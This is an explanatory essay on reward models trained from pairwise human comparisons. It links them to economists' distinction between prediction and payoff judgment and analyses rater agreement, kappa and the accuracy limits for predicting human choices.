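# Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons as a test of whether machines can judge payoffs

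## What is a reward model, and what do economists mean by payoff judgment?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system, such as a chatbot's answer or a summary of an article. Developers train it on pairwise comparisons, in which people called raters look at two outputs for the same request and record which they prefer. The reward model learns to give the preferred output the higher score. It can then score new outputs in place of the raters, faster and more cheaply.

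Reward models bear on a debate in economics about which kinds of mental work machines will take over. One widely held view is that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, while people still decide what each outcome is worth. A reward model seems to do this second kind of work. Whether it does depends on what economists mean by judgment and on what the model's score measures.

### Predicting the state, judging the payoff

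The standard theory of choice under uncertainty breaks every decision into the same parts. A decision maker picks an action x. The world is in some state θ, which the decision maker does not know for sure, and the action and the state together yield a payoff u(x, θ). A prediction is a signal s that sharpens the odds of the various states. The decision maker then picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

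max over x of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Here F(θ | s) is the probability distribution over states, given the signal.

The theory takes the payoff function u as known. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say that somebody has to work it out by thinking through what each action would bring in each state, which takes time and effort. They call this judgment. They assume, rather than derive from their model, that judgment requires human understanding of the situation, and write that "it is not a prediction problem", because no AI of the time could work out a utility function that resides with humans, beyond some rudimentary experimentation in closed environments. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they call judgment uniquely human only "at the moment" and allow that machines might learn it from records of human interventions.

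Radiology is one of the economists' examples. A scan-reading system might report a 66.6% chance that a mass in a patient's liver is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it is not real. These probabilities are predictions. Judgment is working out what a biopsy or doing nothing would be worth in each of the three cases.

The term "payoff judgment" comes from later work by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. They distinguish it from "opportunity judgment", the ability to notice that there is something to start or improve, and describe it as knowing which action to take in a given state. In their example, a physician diagnoses a disease but can name a treatment only some of the time. When the physician can't name one, the payoff is zero, however accurate the diagnosis.

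### The basic model

The 2019 chapter models the distinction with two states of the world and two actions. The safe action has a payoff of S in both states. The risky action has a payoff of either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less, and the decision maker does not know which it is in either state. Before the decision maker has thought about it, the probability of R is v in each state. The chapter assumes that the risky action's expected payoff at that point is no higher than the safe payoff, or vR + (1 − v)r ≤ S, so the safe action is the default.

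The decision maker can replace the guess with knowledge by thinking, but this takes time. In each period of thinking about a state, the decision maker learns the risky action's payoff in that state with probability λ. Otherwise a period passes, and a payoff received one period later is worth only a fraction δ as much.

Suppose the safe action has a payoff of 5 and the risky action has a payoff of either 10 or −2, with even odds in each of two equally likely states. The risky action's expected payoff is 4, so the decision maker chooses the safe action. With a perfect prediction of the state, the decision maker knows which state has come up but still doesn't know the risky action's payoff in it. The expected payoff is still 4 and the safe action is still better, so the prediction adds nothing without judgment.

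If thinking takes no time or effort, judgment without prediction raises the expected payoff to 6.25. The decision maker learns what the risky action yields in both states and takes it only when it yields 10 in both, which happens a quarter of the time. With both prediction and judgment, the decision maker sees the state, works out the risky action's payoff in that state alone, and gets 10 half the time and 5 the other half, or 7.5 on average.

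Thinking takes time, and the delay reduces the 7.5. If each period of thought succeeds half the time and δ is 0.9, the value falls to about 6.8, which is still more than the safe 5. If each period succeeds only one time in ten, the value falls to about 3.9, and it is better to take the 5 without thinking.

In this model, prediction saves thought because people don't have to work out payoffs in states that won't occur. Better prediction therefore makes judgment more valuable, except when people think so quickly that, without a prediction, they would go on to work out the payoffs in the second state too. This is the basis for expecting cheap machine prediction to raise the value of human judgment, at least for a time.

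Not everyone accepts that the expectation still holds. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that AI has now made judgment itself abundant. It holds that a frontier model produces "competent-looking judgment" at a marginal cost close to zero when it ranks job applications or drafts a list of possible diagnoses, while verification, legitimacy and authentic provenance are scarce. "Judgment" here covers much more than attaching a payoff to an action in a state, since a ranking of job applicants can look competent even if no one has worked out what a bad hire would cost. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) keeps the older division between a prediction and a judgment about payoffs, but describes a shift from cheap prediction to cheap evaluation.

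### A card payment

The economists' simplest example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Agrawal and colleagues give no figures for it, but a few invented ones show how much can depend on judgment alone.

Suppose the bank's software estimates a 10% chance of fraud, and fraud would cost the bank 200. Accepting the payment has an expected loss of 0.10 × 200 = 20. Declining costs nothing if the payment is fraudulent, but there is a 90% chance that it offends an honest customer. If that costs the bank 30, declining has an expected loss of 0.90 × 30 = 27, so the bank should accept. If it costs 15, the expected loss is 13.5, so the bank should decline. The best action changes even though the estimated chance of fraud is 10% in both cases.

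The general rule appears in Gans (2026), *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, by one of the three economists. The bank should decline whenever the chance of fraud is at or above a cutoff:

cutoff = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If offending a customer counts as a loss of 30, the cutoff is 30/230, or about 13%. If it counts as 15, the cutoff is 15/215, or about 7%. A 10% risk falls between the two. A better fraud detector would leave fewer payments in that range, and one that always gave a risk of 0% or 100% would make the choice between 15 and 30 irrelevant. But the bank can't learn which cutoff is right from any detector, however good.

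(Declining is not quite the "safe action" of the model, since its cost depends on whether the customer is honest. The division of labor is the same.)

The 15 or the 30 would come partly from a forecast of how many offended customers would close their accounts and what they would have spent, and partly from a decision about how much the bank minds embarrassing a customer at a till. Prediction and judgment are therefore harder to separate in practice than in the formula.

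### Collecting the comparisons

The builders of a reward model ask people which of two things is better and infer a score from the answers, rather than asking anyone for a number like 30.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version of the reward model that later work on language models builds on. The paper deals with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward down. People can recognize a well-scrambled egg, for example, but they cannot easily express one as a function of a robot's sensor readings.

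Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed raters pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Raters could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. One neural network learned a reward function from the answers while another learned to act in ways that increased that reward. With about an hour of human feedback, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. They chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

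Learning a reward from human preferences was not new in 2017. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and co-authors from 2012 and 2014, and that they collect feedback much as Wilson and co-authors did in 2012. Their contribution was making this approach work with deep neural networks and much more complex behavior.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the team released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. To make the reward model, they took a language model they had already trained to write summaries and added an output layer that produces a single number. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to almost any kind of request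 in order to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and had raters rank four to nine outputs at a time to get more comparisons from each sitting. Ranking four outputs yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

### From choices to scores

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a score r and that the chance of a rater choosing output A over output B depends only on the two scores:

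P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap, often written σ(r(A) − r(B)). Christiano and colleagues point out that this resembles the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the probability that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the network until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. For a request x, a chosen output y₁ and a rejected output y₂, the loss is

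loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

and training lowers the average of this quantity over all comparisons. In words, the network pays a penalty for each comparison. The penalty is small if the network gave a high probability to what the rater actually chose, and large if it gave a high probability to the opposite.

| Score gap, A minus B | Predicted chance that a rater chooses A | Loss if the rater chooses A | Loss if the rater chooses B |
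|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one, so training favors small gaps where raters are hard to predict. The formula can produce any probability short of 100% if the gap is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability below 95%. The loss functions in the two later papers on text don't include this assumption.

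Under this formula, the gap between two scores reflects how lopsided the raters' choice is, which need not match how much is at stake. If 73 of every 100 raters choose A over B, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1. If 99 of 100 choose A, it is lowest when the gap is about 4.6. Two versions of a letter that differ by one typing error will get a wide gap if nearly everyone prefers the cleaner one. Two pieces of medical advice that split raters 60 to 40 will get a gap of about 0.4, even if a patient's health depends on the difference.

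### Why only differences matter

Adding 100 to every output's score doesn't change the gaps between scores, the predicted probabilities or the loss. Comparisons therefore don't determine the level of the scores, so developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers written by their raters.

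Scores for language model outputs are even less constrained, because raters compare only outputs for the same request. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one question and subtracting 50 from the score of every answer to another would not change the loss. If scores are comparable across requests, that is because of how the network generalizes, not because of any choice the raters made.

For the card payment, the bank compared an expected loss of 27 with one of 20, so it needed the cost of fraud and the cost of an offended customer in the same unit. A reward model's unit, by contrast, is the log odds of a rater's choice. Its zero point is arbitrary, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether the better of two answers is worth sending.

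### What developers do with the score

None of this prevents the score's ordinary uses. The simplest is a selection procedure called best-of-n, which involves generating several answers to a request, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score.

The other main use is training. Developers let the language model answer many requests, treat the score of each answer as its reward, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

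R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the language model being trained assigns to answer y, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The more an answer's probability has risen, the higher its score must be to offset the penalty. Gans points out that economists know this kind of problem from models of consumer choice. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If β is 1 and one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's becomes about 2.7 times what it was before training.

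Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a request doesn't affect the outcome of either procedure. The same answer still has the highest score, and the likelihood of one answer relative to another doesn't change. Developers don't need a meaningful zero because choosing among answers to a given request depends only on the differences between their scores.

### Three claims about what a reward model can do

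The claim that a reward model can judge could mean three different things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The most modest claim is that a machine can predict a rater's choice. Researchers test this on comparisons held out of training by counting how often the reward model gives the higher score to the output the rater preferred. A harder test uses raters whose choices were all held out of training. In the economists' terms, this is prediction, though an unusual kind, because the model predicts a person's opinion about which output is better.

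A larger claim is that a reward model can stand in for raters on outputs that no person reads. During training, the reward model scores many such outputs, and the language model changes in whatever direction raises the score. Its outputs may drift away from anything that raters compared. Developers try to prevent this. One of the two reasons that Stiennon and colleagues give for their penalty is that it keeps the outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. A high hit rate on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that the reward model can replace raters in this way if those comparisons come from the same source as the training data.

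The largest claim is that a machine can determine what outcomes are worth, which is payoff judgment in the strict sense. Raters see an output but not its consequences. Ouyang and colleagues for a time asked their raters to flag potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use them. They also write that their procedure fits InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

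The bank example shows that a model can predict people's decisions accurately and still get the payoffs wrong. Suppose the bank's officers decide card payments by hand and all act as if an offended customer costs 30, and the bank trains a model on their decisions. The model might match the officers on every payment in a held-out test, and might keep matching what they would have decided for years after they stopped reviewing payments. If an offended customer actually costs 15, the model would also repeat their mistake on every payment with a fraud risk between 7% and 13%, and no test against the officers' decisions would reveal it.

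## How often do people agree with each other, and what limit does that set?

The officers in the bank example all decided alike, so a model could match every one of them. Raters who compare chatbot answers or research reports often choose differently, and when two people pick opposite outputs, no single prediction can match both. This limits a reward model's accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the output people chose. The limit depends on how often raters agree, and it is usually higher than the agreement rate, although researchers often treat the two as the same.

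### How often two raters choose the same output

Inter-rater agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same output. With two options and no ties, guessing gives 50%.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured agreement while building *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models. Three students compared each of 200 sampled pairs of chatbot answers and had to choose one answer every time. They agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was more harmless. Before choosing, they read a list of features that AI models had proposed as important for that request, and picked the five they thought mattered most. Working from a shared list probably raises agreement.

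Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, using 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. They recruited 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, and had three of them judge each pair. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

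Some features of this study raised agreement. Experts had to read both reports in full, and the researchers encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. Before starting, they had to match at least 80% of the researchers' own answers on 20 practice pairs. However, agreement was lowered by the choice of reports. The researchers kept only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. The 71.4% figure therefore applies to trained readers choosing between two decent reports, and is weak evidence of how often people can tell a good report from a bad one.

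Allowing ties changes the agreement rate a great deal. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 raters from a graduate course judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, two raters to a pair, with "no preference" as a third option. The two raters gave the same response 59% of the time. Also counting comparisons where either rater had no preference as agreement raises the figure to 81%. The gap is wider in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas. They gave identical responses only 44% of the time but contradicted each other on just 10% of comparisons, so their agreement could be reported as 44% or 90%. Neither number is comparable with the 71.4% from a forced choice.

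Agreement also varies widely between pairs, which an average doesn't show. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) examines the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, where agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. Raters split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries, while all 22 chose the same summary in another.

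### Correcting for chance

Since guessing alone gives 50%, 71.4% sounds more impressive than it is. A statistic called kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the research reports, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428. Lv and colleagues report the same value for Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, and call it "moderate agreement", following a conventional scale. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Two experts agreed about 75% of the time on law and 67% on the arts. If the students in the RMB study chose the first and second answers equally often, their kappas were 0.40 for helpfulness and 0.72 for harmlessness.

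Chance agreement can exceed 50%. If 80% of choices fell on the same label, two raters choosing independently would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and an observed agreement of 71.4% would give a kappa of only about 0.11. This is a problem when people sort messages into "toxic" and "harmless", for example, because most messages are harmless. It matters less for pairwise comparisons, since researchers can shuffle which output comes first.

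### How often a rater repeats a choice

People may disagree with each other partly because each person's own choices vary. Self-agreement is the share of comparisons on which one rater makes the same choice when asked again later. Few studies measure it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that in widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, reports a small test of how often people repeat their own choices. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases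 (74%) where they had originally called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

With only 75 comparisons, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the range would be wider if it accounted for the comparisons coming from only ten people. Strong and slight preferences differed in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish that difference. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a move from a slight preference to a tie counted as a change, so a forced choice would probably have produced a higher figure.

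In a larger study of choices between payoffs, *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning* (Sifar and Srivastava, 2021), 58 people chose between safe and risky options with matched expected values. They could see the payoffs and probabilities, so they only had to decide which option they preferred. Each person answered 30 problems a week for three weeks. Half of the first week's problems were repeated in the second week and the other half in the third. The median person's self-agreement had a kappa of 0.25 after either delay. For someone who takes the risky option half the time, that means making the same choice again 62.5% of the time. Matched expected values make the choices unusually close, so people are probably more consistent when one option is clearly better.

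Studies of ratings find similar instability. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), people rated the same images twice, six months apart. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.54 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large changes more than small ones. Some of the changes were corrections, where raters lowered a score after noticing a detail they had missed, such as an implausible guide dog or a misused cane.

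Other changes are harder to explain as corrections. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined cases in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, where one person had given the same answer different scores. One rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Another gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that just repeated the prompt. The analysis attributed only one of the inconsistencies to a genuine preference that had changed, and the others to causes such as having no settled view or using the rating scale unevenly. Because the analysis started from inconsistent cases, it doesn't show how common they are.

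### Why raters disagree

If disagreement were only carelessness, developers could treat it as random error and average it away. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most of it is something else. They studied two datasets that keep each rater's individual response. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. (Weighted kappas were 0.27 and 0.39.)

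The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Apparent cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Which reasonable reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
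| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too dangerous to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the system should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
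| Two refusals | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How serious a mistake is, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Preferring either answer is not a mistake. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater errors, and that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request influence more than 75% of disagreements.

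The researchers inferred the categories from the pairs themselves, since nobody asked the raters why they chose each answer. When three of the researchers sorted the same pairs independently, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6. Even when a disagreement has a recognizable reason, each person's taste may not be stable. Someone who likes both brevity and detail might choose the 53-word answer one day and the 356-word answer another.

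How often people agree with themselves could help separate the two explanations. If stable tastes explained every disagreement, people would almost always repeat their own choices, whereas if random variation explained all of it, they would match their own earlier choices no more often than they match other people's. Dsouza and Kovatchev come closest to testing this. Their raters judged the same answers twice, once by choosing between two answers and once by scoring each separately. A rater's scores favored the same answer as their direct choice 60% of the time, barely more than the 59% agreement between two different raters making direct choices. This looks like evidence for random variation, but the change of format may have altered what raters paid attention to. Few pairs were contentious in both formats, which suggests that disagreement depends on how researchers ask the question as well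 as what they ask about. The memory study has no inter-rater figure to compare with the 68%, because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

Whatever its source, disagreement carries information that developers lose when they treat it as error. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons chosen for different levels of agreement. The set with the least agreement produced the least accurate model, but the best model came from a set with mixed levels of agreement, not from the one with the most. Pairs that everyone agrees on may teach a model only to spot obvious faults.

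Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models gave one answer a clear lead on diverging pairs, much as they did on pairs where raters agreed, even when the researchers trained the models on every rater's choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a contested pair should get a narrow gap between scores. When the researchers had a reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer, it got better at telling diverging pairs from agreed ones, improving by 0.16 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

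### Deriving the accuracy limit

Suppose a share p of raters would choose output A over output B, and the rest would choose B. Two raters picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B:

chance that two raters agree = p² + (1 − p)²

A predictor that knows p should always name the more popular output. It then matches a randomly picked rater with probability

best possible accuracy = max(p, 1 − p)

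If 84% of raters prefer A, two random raters agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, while a predictor that always picks A matches a random rater 84% of the time. Two raters agree less often because either of them may be in the minority.

The accuracy limit for a whole set of comparisons is the average of max(p, 1 − p) across the pairs. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the same quantity, expressed as an unavoidable error rate, for labeling emotions in text.

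The same average agreement between raters can set different limits on how accurately a reward model predicts their choices. Suppose two raters agree 73% of the time on average. Raters might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%, which gives an agreement of 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73%. The best predictor is then always right on the unanimous pairs and right half the time on the rest, so the limit is also 73%. If every pair instead splits 84 to 16, average agreement is still about 73%, but the limit is 84% because the best predictor always picks the majority's choice.

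No other pattern with 73% agreement gives a limit outside this range. To see why it can't be lower, note that p² + (1 − p)² is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, with p and 1 − p as the weights. A weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers, so on every pair the best predictor does at least as well as a second rater. To see why it can't be higher, write a for the agreement on a pair. Then

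max(p, 1 − p) = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

When chance agreement is 50%, kappa equals 2a − 1, where a is the average agreement rate, and the limit is at most (1 + √kappa) / 2. The limit reaches this maximum if every pair has the same agreement rate and is lower if agreement varies between pairs, because a square root rises more slowly as its input grows.

The accuracy limit is therefore at least as high as average inter-rater agreement. Researchers have nonetheless called that agreement a ceiling for years. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found the claim in journal papers and university lectures, even though an earlier review had identified 20 systems that scored above inter-rater agreement.

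They tested the claim with simulated raters who labeled each item at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number. A simple model trained on 1,000 of these labels then predicted the labels of 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the raters' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with the raters averaged about 0.35. In further simulations, the model's kappa could still be higher when the two raters had different standards, but it was lower when the researchers withheld enough of the information the raters used. Agreement between raters helped predict how well the model would do, which may be why people mistake it for an upper limit.

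The derivation also explains a result that Sifar and Srivastava describe as odd. A published baseline model of risky choice had matched people's choices in two earlier datasets with kappas of 0.43 and 0.51, well above the 0.25 with which the participants in their own study matched themselves. But someone who favors one option 75 to 25 on every problem has a self-agreement of 62.5%, or a kappa of 0.25, and a predictor that always names the favored option would be right 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5. There is no paradox in a model predicting people better than their own past choices do. (When Sifar and Srivastava applied the same model to their own participants, its kappa was only 0.23. They suspect that developers had fitted it too closely to the earlier data.)

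### What the derivation assumes

The formulas apply only if the raters used to measure agreement and the raters who label the test pairs come from the same pool, choose independently and judge the same kind of pairs. They don't apply if, for example, developers measure agreement among colleagues and then test a reward model on choices by the public. Inoshita makes a similar point about emotion labels. The share p is specific to a particular population following particular instructions, so a limit calculated from it is too.

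Raters must also have to choose. A "no preference" option adds a third response, and the formulas for two no longer apply.

This limit applies to a predictor that is given the request and the two outputs but not told who is choosing. A system told that a particular rater likes short answers could beat the limit wherever stable tastes cause the disagreement. Its limit would depend on how consistently that rater chooses. If we take the memory study's 68% self-agreement at face value, the same formulas give a limit between 68% and 80% for predicting one person's choices. This assumes that the person's second choice is independent of the first, which would be false if people remembered their earlier answers.

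The limit applies to average accuracy over many comparisons, so a model could exceed it by luck on a small test set. A real reward model could also score well below it, because the model may not have learned which output most people prefer.

### Why three raters per pair are not enough

Locating the limit within its range requires knowing how raters split on each pair, which is hard to estimate from a few votes. When raters are evenly divided on a pair, three votes are still unanimous a quarter of the time and split 2 to 1 otherwise. The winning share averages 75%, even though the best predictor could be right only half the time. Calculating the limit directly from the observed shares therefore makes it too high.

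Three forced choices per pair can't locate the limit, however many pairs there are. If p is the chance that a rater picks the first option in a pair, two raters agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p) and three are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). Both depend only on p(1 − p), so the share of unanimous pairs adds nothing to what average agreement already shows. A fourth choice would help, because the share of even splits can differ between sets with the same average agreement. With 73% average agreement, about 20% of pairs would split 2 to 2 if raters always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, but only about 11% would if raters favored one option 84 to 16 on every pair.

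Statistical methods can fill the gap with assumptions, but the answer then depends on the method. Inoshita estimated the limit for a dataset of emotion labels with an average of 3.4 raters per text. With emotions sorted into seven classes, the estimated unavoidable error was 26% by one method and 39% by another, so the same classifier could look close to the limit or far from it. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), by contrast, all 100 raters judged all 400 pairs of answers, which is enough to estimate each pair's split to within about 10 percentage points.

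### When the test label is a majority vote

Many test sets don't use one rater's choice as the correct answer. They use the majority vote of several raters, which is easier to predict. If a share p of raters prefers A, the chance that A wins a vote among three is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Suppose 84% of people prefer one output in a pair and 16% prefer the other. A predictor that names the more popular output will match a single rater 84% of the time and the majority vote of three raters 93% of the time. With more raters, the figure approaches 100%. If people are evenly split, however, either output is equally likely to win the vote, for any odd number of raters.

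Majority voting therefore raises the top of the range but not the bottom. The table gives the range for several levels of agreement, assuming that chance agreement is 50%.

| Average agreement | Kappa | Lowest possible limit, either label | Highest possible limit, one rater's choice | Highest possible limit, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 70% | 82% | 91% |
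| 71.4% | 0.43 | 71% | 83% | 92% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 73% | 84% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 80% | 89% | 96% |
| 86% | 0.72 | 86% | 92% | 98% |

Training a reward model on majority votes also makes its scores understate how much people disagree. When people split 84 to 16 on a pair, the loss is lowest at a score gap of about 1.7 if developers train on individual choices, and about 2.6 if they train on majority votes of three.

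The RMB benchmark takes its labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human votes. GPT-4 scored each answer, and the answer with the higher score was labeled correct. The students' agreement rates of 70% and 86% therefore don't limit accuracy on RMB, since a model could reach 100% by reproducing GPT-4's ranking. But those rates do help in judging the labels. GPT-4's labels matched the students' choices 75.4% of the time on helpfulness, which is within the 70% to 82% range for the limit. On harmlessness they matched 78% of the time, while the best possible predictor would have matched at least 86%. Part of that difference may be due to chance, because the sample was small. Any difference not due to chance means that GPT-4 ranked harmlessness differently from the students in ways that their disagreements with each other can't explain.

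### Is 71.4% an upper bound for the report model?

Lv and colleagues used their experts' choices to train a language model that writes weighted grading criteria for each research question. Another language model grades the reports against the criteria, and a report's score is the weighted average of its grades. Together, the two models do the job of a reward model. The best version gave the higher score to the report the experts preferred in 65.7% of held-out comparisons.

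The researchers call the experts' 71.4% agreement "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. They say their model closes most of the gap to that bound, and that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limited ability.

Two experts agree 71.4% of the time, but the test labels are majority votes of at least three experts. For such labels, 71.4% agreement is consistent with an accuracy limit anywhere from 71.4% to about 92%. The claimed upper bound of 71.4% is correct only if raters are unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly split on all the rest. The limit could be less than 6 points above the model's accuracy, or more than 26 points above it.

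A fairer human benchmark is how often another expert from the same pool would match the majority vote of three others. By the same reasoning, this rate is between 71.4% and 77.5%, depending on how the splits vary from pair to pair. The model falls short of a typical expert by 6 to 12 points.

The claim about ambiguous pairs is only partly right. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of all pairs and split 2 to 1 on the other 42.2%. Suppose the held-out pairs have the same mixture, and the model does no better than guessing on the split ones. To reach 65.7% overall, it would have to be right on about 77% of the unanimous pairs:

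0.578 × 0.77 + 0.422 × 0.50 ≈ 0.657

It would contradict all three experts on nearly a quarter of the pairs where they agreed. If it does better than guessing on the split pairs, it must be wrong on even more of the unanimous ones. Some unanimous votes will be chance agreement on pairs that really divide opinion, but this can't explain the whole shortfall. Even in the extreme case where 71.4% is the true limit, a perfect predictor would be right on about 87% of unanimous pairs.

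The held-out set contains about 565 pairs, so the 65.7% accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points. At the top of that margin, the model would be right on at most about 84% of unanimous pairs, still short of 87%. Split pairs may well account for more than half of the model's errors, as Lv and colleagues suggest, but a model could do better whatever the true limit is. They have the individual votes, so they could check this by reporting accuracy separately for unanimous and split pairs.

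## How often does a reward model choose as a held-out person would?

A reward model usually predicts one person's choice about as well as another person would, but less well than a panel of people would. In tests published between 2020 and 2026, accuracy on human choices mostly falls between 60% and 75%. Accuracy depends heavily on the test, especially on whose choices it uses and whether it includes choices where the rater had little or no preference.

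### New comparisons or new people

When developers hold out comparisons at random, the raters who made them have usually supplied training data too. If those raters share a habit, such as favoring answers with bullet points, the reward model can learn the habit and do well on the test without predicting other people's choices well. Holding out all of a rater's comparisons prevents this.

When Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, they divided their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of held-out raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters who had supplied training data.

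The training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A reward model predicted their choices about as accurately as another training rater would have, and predicted new raters' choices about 3 percentage points less accurately. Both results may be well below the best possible accuracy, because 72.6% agreement is consistent with a limit anywhere from 73% to 84%.

The drop might have been larger with more varied raters. The contractors had all passed the same screening test, worked from the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Holding out a fifth of them therefore tests whether a reward model can predict another member of the team, not a member of the public. The researchers also hired a second set of raters without screening them. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, but that figure is not a benchmark for the 69.6% because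 the 69.6% comes from the screened team.

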